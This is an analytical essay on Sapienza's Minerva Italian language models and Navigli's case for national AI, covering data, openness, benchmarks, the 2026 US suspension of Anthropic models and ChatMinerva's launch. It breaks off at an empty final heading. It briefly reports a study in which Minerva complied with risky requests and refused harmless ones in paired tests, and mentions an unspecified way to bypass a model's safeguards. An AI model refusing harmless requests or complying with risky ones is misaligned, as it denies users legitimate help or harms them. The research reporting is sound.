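# Roberto Navigli on why Italy and Europe need their own language models

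## Roberto Navigli and the first Minerva models, 2024

Roberto Navigli is a professor of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, at Sapienza University of Rome. He leads Minerva, a family of language models that his group trains from scratch on Italian and English text. Since the first release in April 2024, he has also argued in newspapers, in interviews and at events that Italy and Europe should build this technology themselves instead of depending on foreign companies. Much of his argument relies on Minerva as a working example, so judging it requires knowing what he released in 2024 and how closely that matches his description.

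His earlier work was about the meaning of words. In AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Roberto Navigli* (2025) he looks back on BabelNet, which he began around 2009 with €1.3 million from the European Research Council. BabelNet is a network of concepts, each linked to related concepts and to the words that express it in different languages. The Italian word *calcio*, for example, is linked to several concepts (football, calcium, a kick). Navigli's team built it by merging WordNet, a computational dictionary of English, with the Wikipedia entries that had the same meanings, and later added other resources. By 2025 it covered 600 languages and 23 million concepts and entities. With a second European grant, of €1.5 million according to his profile at Sapienza University of Rome, Navigli extended the work from words to whole sentences.

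Adobe and the EU's intellectual property office were among those interested in BabelNet, and in 2016 Navigli co-founded a spin-off company, Babelscape. In March 2025 he was its scientific director, and the company and his university group, Sapienza NLP, had about 20 people each, some of whom worked for both. Babelscape contributed to Minerva. Navigli therefore has a commercial as well as an academic interest when he argues that Italy needs more Italian language technology.

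### Training from scratch and adapting

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start at random values in pretraining from scratch. The developers feed in text, compare the network's prediction with the token that follows, and adjust the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, they have a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions. To turn it into a chatbot, they train it further on example requests and answers, a step called instruction tuning.

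Pretraining is the expensive part of building a language model, but a research group can avoid it by adapting an existing model. Companies such as Meta, with Llama, and the French firm Mistral let anyone download their models' parameters, and a group can train one of these models further on Italian. Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, traces how Italian researchers did this in 2023 and 2024. Camoscio, for example, is a version of Llama tuned on some 50,000 instructions that GPT-3.5 translated from English into Italian.

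Adapting an existing model is cheap, but the new developer inherits the original developer's choices of vocabulary and training text. Meta disclosed that 0.11% of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, or roughly 2 billion, were Italian, but it did not release the texts. Minerva 7B was trained on about 500 times as much Italian.

"From scratch" refers only to Minerva's parameters, which did not come from an existing model. The network follows Mistral's published design, and Navigli's group trained it on Nvidia chips with software from the American company MosaicML.

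### The two releases of 2024

Sapienza University of Rome announced the first three Minerva models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, in *AI made in Italy* on 23 April 2024. Navigli said their special feature was that his team had "built and trained [them] from scratch using open access texts", whereas existing Italian models were adaptations of Llama and Mistral, "whose training data are still unknown". A year later he told AIhub that he had wanted the project to build practical know-how that Italian academia lacked, to produce a model with Italian in its pretraining from the start, and to be fully open source so that others could contribute.

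Minerva was funded by FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), a programme for 2022–2025 led by Italy's National Research Council. FAIR's money came from the PNRR, the national recovery plan that the European Union finances. Its budget of €115 million covered the whole programme, of which Minerva was one part. Navigli co-leads FAIR's work on large language models. CINECA, a publicly funded Italian computing consortium, provided time on its Leonardo supercomputer. The group ran 128 of Leonardo's processors together for several weeks for the largest model of 2024.

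At the launch, Navigli said that each model had learned from over 500 billion words. That roughly fits the 3B model, which Sapienza NLP says was trained on 660 billion tokens, but the 1B model was trained on 200 billion and the smallest on 70 billion. The 3B model performed poorly, scoring 26% on an Italian version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. In *The Invalsi Benchmarks* (2024), outside researchers called it "still relatively small and with limited performance".

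Sapienza's April announcement used the word "first", but Nissim lists two earlier models trained from scratch on Italian: GePpeTto in 2020, with 117 million parameters, and IT5 in 2022, trained on about 41 billion words. She worked on both, so she has a stake in the history. Neither comes near Minerva's scale, so "first family of *large* language models" is defensible.

The second release, Minerva 7B, came out on 26 November 2024. It had 7 billion parameters and, unlike the April models, a version that could hold a conversation. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *The Italian way to future chatbots*, a team of 15 worked on it for more than five months. ANSA's *New version of Italian response to ChatGPT presented* (2024) described it as Italy's answer to ChatGPT and quoted Navigli, who called it "the first pre-trained model in Italian style ChatGpt" and stressed the work on safety.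 His group, Sapienza NLP, was more careful, advising readers on its *Minerva Tech Page* to take comparisons with commercial chatbots "with caution" because those are far larger. The same page compares Minerva with Modello Italia, a 9-billion-parameter model from the company iGenius, which also pretrained with a focus on Italian but kept its data private. Minerva's claim to be first therefore rests mostly on its openness.

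The conversational version is also less home-grown than the base model. Sapienza NLP lists about 255,000 English examples in the instruction data, 208,000 Italian ones and 120,000 of code. The group machine-translated about 61,000 of the Italian examples from English. GPT-4 and Mistral generated about 14,000 of the safety examples, which GPT-4 then translated and people checked. In the last stage of training, a model built on Llama 3.1 scored Minerva's answers. None of this is unusual. Navigli's contrast with adapted models still holds for pretraining, but much less well for the chatbot that the public tried.

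### What went into Minerva 7B

Sapienza NLP's *Model Card for Minerva-7B-base-v1.0*, the technical description that accompanies the download, lists the training data as 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian, 1.14 trillion of English and 200 billion of code. The group used some of the Italian text more than once.

| Text | Distinct tokens (billions) | Tokens used in training (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian web pages (RedPajama V2) | 688 | 894 |
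| Italian web pages (CulturaX) | 158 | 237 |
| Italian Wikipedia, books and law | 5 | 5 |
| English web pages (FineWeb) | 1,076 | 1,076 |
| English Wikipedia, books, science papers, forums | 68 | 68 |
| Computer code | 201 | 201 |
| Total | 2,196 | 2,481 |

A second route to the total gives the same answer. Training ran for 591,558 steps, and each step used a batch that the card rounds to "4M" tokens. In computing that usually means 4 × 1,048,576, or 4,194,304, which is also exactly 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, the longest passage the model accepts. Multiplying,

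591,558 × 4,194,304 ≈ 2.481 trillion.

The published figures are therefore consistent. They also show that the 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian processed in training came from at most about 851 billion tokens of unique text, so a quarter of the Italian training was repetition.

### Why vocabulary and data matter for Italian

*Minerva LLMs*, a paper by Orlando, Moroni and colleagues for the Italian computational linguistics conference of December 2024, presents the group's technical case for training a model from scratch. It begins with vocabulary. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers make the list by merging the character sequences that occur most often in a sample. If the sample is mostly English, the tokenizer keeps common English words whole and breaks Italian words into fragments.

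Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, measures this. On Italian web text it is 1.87 for Mistral-7B and 1.32 for Minerva 7B. A model writes one token at a time, so fewer tokens mean faster and cheaper output. The saving can be larger for long texts, because a standard part of these networks compares every token with every other, and that work grows with the square of the length. On these figures, Minerva would need about half as many comparisons as Mistral for the same Italian text. The group lowered Italian fertility by building Minerva's list of 51,200 tokens from equal amounts of Italian and English plus some code. Minerva's fertility is also slightly lower in English, at 1.26 against Mistral's 1.32.

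This is an advantage over Mistral, but it doesn't require pretraining from scratch. Google's Gemma-7B, with a vocabulary five times as large, matches Minerva 7B's fertility of 1.56 on Italian Wikipedia. More awkwardly for the argument, Navigli's own group showed how to lower an existing model's fertility. In *Optimizing LLMs for Italian*, Moroni, Puccetti and colleagues (2025) replaced Mistral's vocabulary with the one from the smaller Minerva models, which cut its Italian fertility by 25%; for Llama 3.1 the cut was 16%. They then trained the altered models on about 12 billion tokens, half a percent of what Minerva 7B needed. With one of the simpler replacement methods, Mistral's average on Italian tests rose slightly, from 65.4 to 66.9. They still call training from scratch the best approach to fertility for groups that can afford it.

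Data composition is the better reason, because only the developer who pretrains a model chooses all of its training text. Orlando and colleagues argue that this control allows for culturally relevant material and fewer biases from English sources, a claim Navigli later emphasized much more. The group made little use of this control in 2024. Web pages supply over 99% of the Italian tokens, while books account for about 0.3 billion and European and Italian legal texts for 3.3 billion. Filtering the web takes substantial resources, so the team relied on collections that others had already processed. For RedPajama, the largest Italian source, they automatically scored how closely each document's language resembled Wikipedia's and dropped the worst-scoring group. They also removed near-copies within each web crawl, but not between crawls.

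The paper reports results on ten standard English tests translated into Italian. Minerva 7B averages 60.0, Mistral-7B 60.5 and Llama 3.1 8B 61.3, while LLaMAntino-2, an Italian adaptation of Llama 2, gets 55.5. Minerva did best of the tested models at translating from English into Italian. Its average is roughly level with those of company models of its size, which is respectable for a university group. The scores don't show that pretraining on Italian beats a good foreign model in Italian, at least on translated tests, which the authors call "far from ideal".

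### How open is it?

Navigli has treated openness as central from the start. In April 2024 he said that transparency about training would strengthen trust and was a first step towards verifying compliance with the law. Navigli (2025) made a stronger claim in *Collaborazione pubblico-privato Solo così può nascere l'AI che ridefinirà il nostro domani*, writing that Minerva's status as a public project guarantees transparency and makes its data and algorithms verifiable, unlike the opaque models of Big Tech. The group describes its models as "truly-open (data and model)" in their model cards, and says on its technical page that other researchers can replicate the model.

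The European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit resource at Radboud University in the Netherlands, checks claims of this kind. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), treat openness as a matter of degree with many components, from training data to licence. In the Index's *Minerva* entry, updated in March 2026, the model does well on several components because anyone can download both the base and the conversational version, the licence is permissive, and there is a scientific paper. Its assessment of the data is mixed, because the group shares the mixture but did not use everything in the collections it names and provides no dataset containing the text it selected. The Index also found no training code and no datasheet, a document describing how a dataset was created.

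Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, separates four things a developer can disclose: the list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. Sapienza NLP has published the first two and, in the 2024 paper, a good part of the filtering method. An outsider can therefore assemble a similar corpus and study, say, the balance between law and web text. But a publisher or private citizen who wants to know whether a particular page went into Minerva can't tell from a list of collections, because the group used only a selection from them. That check is close to the legal verification Navigli had in mind. In an Open Source Initiative forum thread, *On the current definition of Open Source AI*, one participant cited Minerva as proof that fully open AI is feasible, and another then looked for the sampled training data and couldn't find it.

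Blankvoort cautions that an openly licensed collection can still contain copyrighted material. Calling texts "open access" therefore means that anyone can reach them, but gives little indication of whether their authors agreed to this use.

Minerva still ranks far above commercial rivals such as Llama and Mistral's own models in the August 2026 list of the European Open Source AI Index, which appears to run from most to least open. It is 19th of more than 120 entries, behind several European projects, including the Swiss Apertus and the French Lucie.

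Minerva's open parameters have already let outside researchers examine the conversational model's internal activity. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) put a falsehood into a question about something else, and Minerva answered as if it were true for 18 of 25 facts. By erasing the internal signal for the false word, they restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases where a trace of it was still detectable inside the model. Outsiders could do the same with Llama but not with ChatGPT, because the method requires a model's parameters but not its training text. The study therefore supports open weights more than the open data on which Navigli's contrast depends.

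Sapienza NLP does not appear to have answered the Index directly. The closest thing to a reply is a promise on its technical page, in a passage about the instruction examples, to release "soon" the data not yet online. At that point four Italian datasets had no link. By August 2026 its model card linked to the two datasets the group had translated, but still not to the 21,426 safety examples or the 4,843 Italian conversations.

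## The November 2025 newspaper article on dependence, culture and data

On 24 November 2025, a year after the release of Minerva 7B, Navigli published an article on page 33 of a national newspaper (*Corriere della Sera*, according to Babelscape's *AI and Information*). He signed it as a Sapienza professor and co-founder of Babelscape. In it, he calls language models strategic infrastructure, like energy or transport, and writes that they can affect a country's autonomy, culture and even democracy. He therefore argues that Italy should build its own, using the country's archives, through a collaboration between public research and private companies.

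### Dependence and the American shutdown of June 2026

The article ends with a warning that Italy cannot risk someone abroad "turning off the taps". Navigli gave no example, but one came less than seven months later. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans. It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

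The restriction lasted 18 days. The Department of Commerce lifted it on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Bove (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. A few American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The department can reimpose the restriction if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to restrict access to models a "kill switch".

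Navigli's warning was sound, because a foreign government took a commercial product away from Italian users without notice and can do so again. The episode is weaker support for the case for Minerva, though. Anthropic's other models kept working, so an Italian firm that used Fable 5 could have moved to a slightly older model from the same supplier. The firm lost access to one of the best models in the world for 18 days, and Minerva 7B was no substitute for it.

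The comparison with energy also holds only for some models. A model that runs on its owner's servers is like gas from a pipeline, because the owner can cut off the supply at any moment. But once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the copy keeps working whatever its maker or its maker's government decides. An Italian hospital that ran Llama on its own machines would have been as safe from an order like the one in June as a hospital that ran Minerva, because the protection comes from open weights, not the model's nationality. An Italian team could also train a successor if foreign companies stopped publishing their models, but it would still depend on American chips, since Leonardo runs on Nvidia processors.

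In *Le facili sirene della sovranità tecnologica*, Stefano da Empoli (2026), a columnist for the Italian magazine Formiche, argued for a calmer view while the models were still off. He writes that the shock was understandable and that Europe does need its own technology champions, but that Europeans were mainly responsible for preventing them from emerging. He blames a preference for regulating other people's inventions, a single market that is still fragmented, and bureaucracy that burdens small firms and newcomers most. Even if all of that vanished overnight, European rivals to the American and Chinese companies would still be years away. In the meantime, he argues, using AI widely matters at least as much as making it.

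He would therefore replace foreign suppliers only "surgically", in sensitive uses. His example is the French secret services, which announced that they would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with the French firm ChapsVision. ChapsVision has revenues of €200 million, while Palantir has revenues of $4.5 billion and spends nearly $600 million a year on research. Da Empoli doubts that Europe could repeat this on a large scale. Most European companies are small, and they would get worse technology at a higher price from suppliers with less money to defend against cyberattacks.

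Much of this is compatible with the Corriere article, because Navigli does not ask companies to give up foreign suppliers. The disagreement is about how closely language models resemble infrastructure. If they are like the electricity grid, Italy has a reason to want domestic supply for every use, and da Empoli's point about cost is then a strong objection to that. If only some uses are critical, a modest national capability alongside foreign products is easier to defend.

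A cheaper first step may also be for companies to learn which AI suppliers they depend on and make it easier to switch. Bondi (2026), in *La sovranità dell'IA non è più solo una questione di dati*, reports an IBM study in which only 14% of Italian executives said they fully understood which AI suppliers, models and infrastructure their companies depended on. Across Europe, 73% of business leaders said that changing their main supplier or model would be difficult. IBM sells products for this problem, so it has a reason to stress it. Still, a company that can't switch suppliers gains little from having an Italian one available. The aim Bondi describes is to keep a choice of supplier, since Europe will still need foreign chips and cloud services.

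### Does an Italian model know Italy better?

Navigli's second argument is that an Italian model knows the national language and culture better than foreign models of equal size. He compares the Italian model to a native speaker who lives in the country, and the foreign models to a foreigner who sees it through an English speaker's glasses. As evidence he cites the first Italian benchmarks, or standard tests, which he says his group created in 2023. *ITA-Bench* (Moroni, Conia and colleagues, 2024), which Navigli co-authored, describes the suite of the same name that the group later published and used for Minerva.

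ITA-Bench contains 18 benchmarks. Ten are automatic translations of well-known English tests in areas such as science, arithmetic and common sense. When the group checked translations of 100 science questions, they rejected 23% of those from one version of their translation model and 8% of those from another. Even when the translation is perfect, the questions were written for English speakers, so these ten tests are poor evidence of how well a model can answer questions about Italian culture. Moroni and colleagues report an average of 57.2 for Minerva 7B on them, lower than the 60.0 that Orlando and colleagues reported, perhaps because Moroni's group tested the model at an earlier stage of its training. Minerva 7B scores lower than Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in both papers.

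The other eight benchmarks come from datasets that already existed in Italian, most of them from competitions between research groups. On six of them, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. On QUANDHO and DISCOTEX, the model is instead given a list of options and has to pick one. The scores below are percentages for the base models.

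| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | Minerva 7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhigliottinAI | Find the word that links five others | 25 | 45.8 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| QUANDHO | Answer questions on Italian history, 1900–1950 | 25 | 26.1 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| DISCOTEX | Choose the sentence that continues a paragraph | 20 | 17.9 | 56.1 | 59.4 |
| WiC | Decide if a word means the same in two sentences | 50 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 55.4 |
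| AMI | Recognise misogynist tweets | 50 | 56.2 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| NERMuD | Label names as people, places or organisations | 33 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| PRELEARN | Decide if one concept is needed to learn another | 50 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 50.1 |
| PreTENS | Judge whether a sentence relates two concepts sensibly | 50 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| Average | | 37.9 | 47.6 | 61.7 | 63.3 |

GhigliottinAI is the best support for Navigli's claim. It uses games from *L'Eredità*, a popular Italian television quiz, that require knowledge of Italian phrases and references. Minerva 7B solved 253 of the 553 games and Mistral solved 223. The 30-game lead could be luck, but Minerva 3B also solved 253, with less than half of Mistral's parameters. Moroni and colleagues suggest that training on Italian documents may be the key, but that training need not start from scratch. LLaMAntino-3-ANITA, an Italian adaptation of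 Meta's Llama 3, had the best score in their comparison at 48.5%, and Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 was just behind at 47.9%.

Minerva did barely better than guessing on history, while Mistral got almost three quarters right. That looks very bad for a model that is supposed to know Italy, but it does not show that Minerva knows no Italian history.

Minerva also scored at guessing level on DISCOTEX, the only other multiple-choice test, so it may have struggled with the format rather than the content. Without those two tests, the averages are 56.1 for Minerva, 60.8 for Mistral and 62.4 for Llama, which narrows Minerva's gap from fifteen points to about five or six.

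Outside researchers found a larger gap. Magnini, Madeddu and colleagues (2025), in *A Leaderboard for Benchmarking LLMs on Italian*, tested 23 open models on ten tasks written in Italian, including hate speech detection, news summaries and questions from medical entrance exams. Because a small change in wording can change a model's answers, they gave each task in several wordings and combined the results:

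score = best result × (1 − (best result − average result)).

A model that gets 60% with its best wording and 50% on average therefore scores 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. When the researchers included a few solved examples in each request, the two versions of Minerva 7B came last, with 35.7 for the conversational version and 35.1 for the base. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.4, the Chinese Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.0, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 46.6 with only 4 billion parameters. Three of the seven authors work for Domyn, an Italian company that builds competing models, but FAIR, which funded Minerva, also supported this work. The tasks test the use of Italian more than knowledge of Italy, so the results are mainly evidence against the "language" half of Navigli's claim.

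ITALIC is a more suitable test of the cultural half. It has 10,000 multiple-choice questions on language, culture and common sense, taken from Italian public exams. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes it as more representative than translated tests. Navigli's article cites no scores on ITALIC or any other benchmark.

The words "of equal size" also matter. Comparing models of equal size makes sense for a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the training text, or for a hospital whose computers can run only a small model, but most people can open ChatGPT or Gemini in a browser. Navigli had made a stronger claim two months before the article, at the Italian Cultural Institute in London. According to AgenziaCULT's *IA, all'Iic di Londra incontro con Roberto Navigli e la sua "Minerva"*, he said that Minerva could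 be more accurate than larger models. That may be true of particular tasks, but the best model that Magnini and colleagues tested, a Gemma with 27 billion parameters, scored 57.4.

The image of the native speaker fits Minerva only loosely, because nearly half of its training text was English. If English text gives a model an English speaker's perspective, that applies to Minerva too. Any cultural advantage has to come from its training text having a much larger share of Italian than is usual. A clean test of this would train two otherwise identical models on different mixtures of the two languages. ITA-Bench compares models that differ in many other ways, so its results can't isolate the effect of the Italian text.

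In London, Navigli also said that generative AI inevitably carries points of view and that Minerva brings an Italian one. None of these benchmarks can confirm or refute this, because they only count correct answers.

### The limits of language models

Navigli expects readers to object that the power of Big Tech is out of reach. He answers that Italy can compete with creativity, brains and passion, and that the sums required are in the millions, not billions. He adds that current models still have obvious limits: their reasoning is fragile, they do not learn very dynamically, and they cannot plan.

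The points about reasoning and planning were already doubtful when he made them. In July 2025, four months before the article, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. To find such proofs, a system has to sustain a long argument and choose intermediate goals, which is a form of planning.

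Navigli used these limits to suggest that a small team still had an opportunity. The Olympiad results weaken this suggestion, because they came from two of the best-funded developers in the world. The results do less to weaken his remark about learning, because producing a proof doesn't test learning. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developers train it again. Navigli told the London audience that their prompts would make Minerva grow, which could happen only through later training.

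Navigli sees sustainability as the real frontier, by which he means efficient models that run offline on small devices and that anyone can adopt and improve. Such models don't have to beat the largest ones at mathematics. In London he said that Minerva uses less water and energy than "monsters" like Gemini and ChatGPT. This is plausible for a single answer, since the computation for each token grows roughly with the number of parameters in use, but a foreign model with 7 billion parameters has nearly the same advantage. Minerva's specific advantage is its Italian vocabulary, which encodes the same Italian text in about 29% fewer tokens than Mistral's.

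### Opening public and publishers' archives

Navigli writes that a language model is only as good as the data it uses, and that Italy hardly exploits its enormous stock of information. He gives several examples of good practice. The chatbot Norma searches the database of the Chamber of Deputies' work. CatIA and Alphy let users explore the culture ministry's digitised heritage, robots guide visitors in museums, and hospital applications help doctors write their reports. He would extend this approach to structured and personal data, audio and video, for uses ranging from education and transport to security and defence.

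These examples don't all support a national model. An archive can be used to train a model, or a program can search it when a user asks a question and pass the relevant documents to a model, which then writes the answer. Norma, as Navigli describes it, works the second way, and a foreign model with open weights could do the same job with the same database. The examples are therefore a better argument for opening Italian archives than for pretraining an Italian model on them.

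The distinction also matters for privacy. Navigli says that any use of these data must respect privacy, but he does not explain how. A hospital that keeps patients' records in a searchable database can control who sees each record and delete individual records. If the records become training text, a model may reproduce parts of them, and removing one person's data afterwards is hard. Sapienza NLP already warns that Minerva's base model may contain personal information from its web text. In its summary of the article, Babelscape refers to making good data available in "trusted environments", which suggests controlled access.

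Navigli gives news a central place. He writes that a national model could help journalists analyse archives, check sources and produce content, and could give readers new ways to explore articles and books. Publishers would have to work with developers, and he thinks the whole sector would regain value. News archives would improve the quality of the training data more than they would increase its quantity. A newspaper that had published 200 articles of 500 words a day for 50 years would have an archive of about 1.8 billion words, or 2.4 billion of Minerva's tokens. That is only 0.2% of the Italian text used to train Minerva 7B, but about eight times as much as all the Italian books in the training data.

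Such a deal would conflict with another part of the article, where Navigli praises Minerva because outsiders can verify its data. Publishers who sell access to their archives are unlikely to let a developer give the text away, and hospitals can't publish patients' records. Sapienza could therefore release less of Minerva's training data if the model relied more on text that its competitors lack.

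Babelscape, which Navigli co-founded, could also profit from the collaboration he recommends. At the Corriere event at Sapienza, where the newspaper's editor was on the panel, he presented Babelscape Vera, an automatic fact-checking system. Babelscape describes it as a tool for media organisations and public institutions, the same groups whose archives he wants to open. He disclosed his role under the article, and his interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it makes the terms missing from the proposal important, above all who would get access to public archives, at what price, and whether Babelscape's competitors would get it too.

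## The ChatMinerva launch of June 2026 and how testers judged it

Sapienza NLP and Babelscape launched ChatMinerva to the public at the beginning of June 2026, six months after the Corriere article. Zazoom's *La Sapienza presenta Chat Minerva il nuovo assistente Ai multimodale* (2026) carried a RomaToday report about it on 4 June. Minerva 7B could only converse in writing. According to Babelscape, users can also speak to ChatMinerva, and can give it photographs, scanned pages, scientific articles and reports to interpret or summarise. It searches the web, and a separate component screens users' messages and the model's answers.

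The assistant also handles much longer texts than Minerva 7B, which could take in 4,096 tokens, or about 3,100 Italian words, including the conversation so far. The developers raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, by continuing the model's training. They then tuned it on millions of example requests and answers, up from roughly 600,000 for Minerva 7B. Some of the new examples included images.

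Babelscape describes ChatMinerva as a research project developed entirely in Italy, with an open approach and full control over every stage of development. Babelscape does not say in its announcement where the image-reading part came from, or whether outsiders can download the new model's parameters, as they can with Minerva 7B's.

### How web search helps a small model

On its own, a model knows nothing about events after its training. ChatMinerva gets around this much as the parliamentary chatbot Norma does, by looking up documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a user asks on Monday who won Sunday's Roma match. Such systems usually work like this:

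1. The software turns the question into a search query and sends it to a search engine, in this case DuckDuckGo.
2. The search engine returns a list of web pages.
3. The software extracts the text of the top pages and keeps the passages that best match the question.
4. It combines these passages, the question and an instruction to answer from the passages into one long input.
5. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual. Because the score now appears in the input, the model is likely to repeat it correctly.

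This especially helps small models, which can store fewer facts in their parameters and now only need to find a fact and rephrase it. But the model still has to read well, and Minerva 7B had trouble with that. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a community benchmark, Minerva 7B found the right answers to questions about a text but consistently added unrelated material.

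A model that reads web pages also needs to avoid repeating their errors. When Davide and Collovà stated a falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, Minerva 7B accepted the falsehood for only one to four of 25 facts. But it usually accepted falsehoods included in questions about something else. They did not test web search, but a false detail on a web page could get into an answer in a similar way if the user never asked about it.

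The same study suggests why the developers added a separate safety filter. Davide and Collovà wrote 124 pairs of nearly identical requests, one risky and one harmless. Minerva 7B complied with both requests in 59 pairs and gave cautious refusals to both in another 20, so it often treated the two alike. A filter can catch some risky requests before the model answers them. Babelscape gives no error rate for its filter.

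DuckDuckGo is an American company, so ChatMinerva depends on a foreign supplier for information about recent events. This dependence is milder than the one Navigli warned about in November, because the developers could switch to another search engine and the model would keep working in the meantime.

### How Navigli presented it

At the launch, Navigli said the team wanted to show that Italy and Europe can build "frontier AI technology". He added that dozens of researchers, doctoral students and collaborators had built ChatMinerva with "far more passion than budget", and that the technology could become a foundation for competitive products. *ChatMinerva, the Italian AI with real-time web access, arrives*, published in Italy's main business daily, Il Sole 24 Ore, was nearly as enthusiastic. It called ChatMinerva's reliability unprecedented for a model developed entirely in Italy, but acknowledged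 that the features were new only by Italian standards.

The launch also brought Navigli onto national television. La7's *Minerva, l'IA italiana che sfida i giganti. Intervista a Roberto Navigli*, dated 9 June, covered, among other topics, how much energy AI consumes and how people can use it without losing their ability to think.

Navigli had already argued in London that Minerva uses less energy than the large chatbots. Web search increases the energy ChatMinerva uses per answer, because the model has to process the retrieved pages as well as the question. If a 20-word question brings in 3,000 words of web text, the model processes about 150 times as much text. The larger assistants also search the web, so ChatMinerva probably still uses less energy per answer.

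Lanuto (2026) raised the worry about thinking again, asking in the headline of *ChatMinerva, il chatbot della "Sapienza"* whether the assistant was a challenge to the AI giants or yet another shortcut for students. A student who asks for a summary instead of reading the article skips the same work whether the model is Italian or American.

### A journalist's trial

The journalist Alessandro Longo, in *How does ChatMinerva respond?*, tried the assistant for Il Sole 24 Ore soon after the launch. He started with an old riddle: a brick weighs one kilo plus half a brick, so how much does it weigh? If the brick weighs x kilos, half of it weighs x/2, and

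x = 1 + x/2, so x/2 = 1 and x = 2.

ChatMinerva answered 1.5 kilos. It had added half a kilo to the one kilo, instead of half the brick's weight. Checking the answer would have exposed the mistake, because half of a 1.5-kilo brick weighs 0.75 kilos, and adding one kilo gives 1.75. ChatMinerva then said that the object had the same weight as twice its mass, which is nonsense. ChatGPT gave the right answer and the equation.

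The wording bothered Longo more than the arithmetic. ChatMinerva had called the brick a tile, an embarrassing mistake for a model whose main selling point is its Italian. It also had trouble following instructions. When Longo asked for an article on a topic, it summarised a news item instead, and when he asked for a summary of a news story, it wrote a few lines and did not expand them on request. The web search may explain why it didn't write the article. If the software retrieves a news story about the topic, a weak model may simply summarise it.

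Longo reports only a handful of requests and no scores from this informal trial, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. The trial therefore shows that ChatMinerva could fail at ordinary tasks, but not how often it did. The riddle is so well known that its solution may appear many times in a large model's training data. A version with new numbers would test reasoning better, such as a brick that weighs two kilos plus a third of a brick, where the answer is three kilos.

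But more systematic tests had found similar faults in Minerva 7B. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, the model regularly put irrelevant material about television series or celebrities into its summaries, and occasionally wrote programming instructions instead. In a test of rewriting Italian sentences in gender-neutral language, it mostly left masculine forms unchanged. ChatMinerva's much larger set of examples should have reduced such problems, but Longo's experience suggests it did not remove them.

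### Is the model simply too small?

Antonio Cisternino, an AI researcher at the University of Pisa, told Longo that the failed riddle was no surprise. ChatMinerva comes directly from Minerva 7B, and he considers 7 billion parameters very few by current standards. He said models this small are more likely to invent facts or ignore instructions. Longo cites an estimate of almost 2 trillion parameters for OpenAI's models, which would make them nearly 300 times as large, although they use only a small share of those parameters for each answer. Navigli had already announced a 20-billion-parameter version for the autumn.

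Size is surely only part of the explanation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as Minerva 7B, and Longo recalls that models of its generation failed the same riddle. Small models have also improved a great deal since then. In the tests by Magnini and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, scored well above Minerva 7B in Italian. Google can spend far more on training data and tuning, so Minerva's weakness probably has as much to do with how it was trained as with its size.

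Antonio Chella, a professor of robotics at the University of Palermo, was also trying ChatMinerva. He found that its answers were often terse and said the work was still at an early stage. Longo adds that people in the field are curious about the project and that it deserves encouragement.

Longo judges ChatMinerva generously. He compares it to a home-built hatchback that shouldn't be raced against Formula One cars, and concludes that people should judge each model for what it is, not for failing to be a Silicon Valley giant. That is a reasonable way to judge a university research project, but Navigli himself brought up the "frontier", which in AI normally means the most capable models available at a given time. ChatMinerva is nowhere near that level, so Longo's defence works only if Navigli gives up the word. In November, Navigli had made the narrower claim that Italian models know Italy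 better than foreign models of equal size.

His statement that he wanted to show what was possible can also be read more modestly, as describing a goal and not necessarily ChatMinerva itself. The launch is then evidence that a university group and a small company can build a working assistant that reads images and searches the web. That is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of the value of pretraining a model in Italy, because the same search, document and safety tools could be built around Gemma. Putting Gemma and Minerva into the same assistant and comparing their answers in Italian would be a better test.

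The remark about passion and budget is harder to reconcile with Navigli's November claim that Italy could compete with passion and a budget of millions, not billions. ChatMinerva is the closest thing so far to a test of that claim. If it falls short for lack of money, passion was not enough, and it is still unclear how much money would be.

How far a small budget excuses the model's faults also depends on who will use it. Babelscape says it is turning Minerva into a "production-ready solution" for public administration, healthcare, defence, culture and education. Someone trying the model out of curiosity can laugh at the brick answer, but a hospital that wants reliable summaries of medical reports has no reason to accept worse ones because the team had little money.

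### Training on users' conversations

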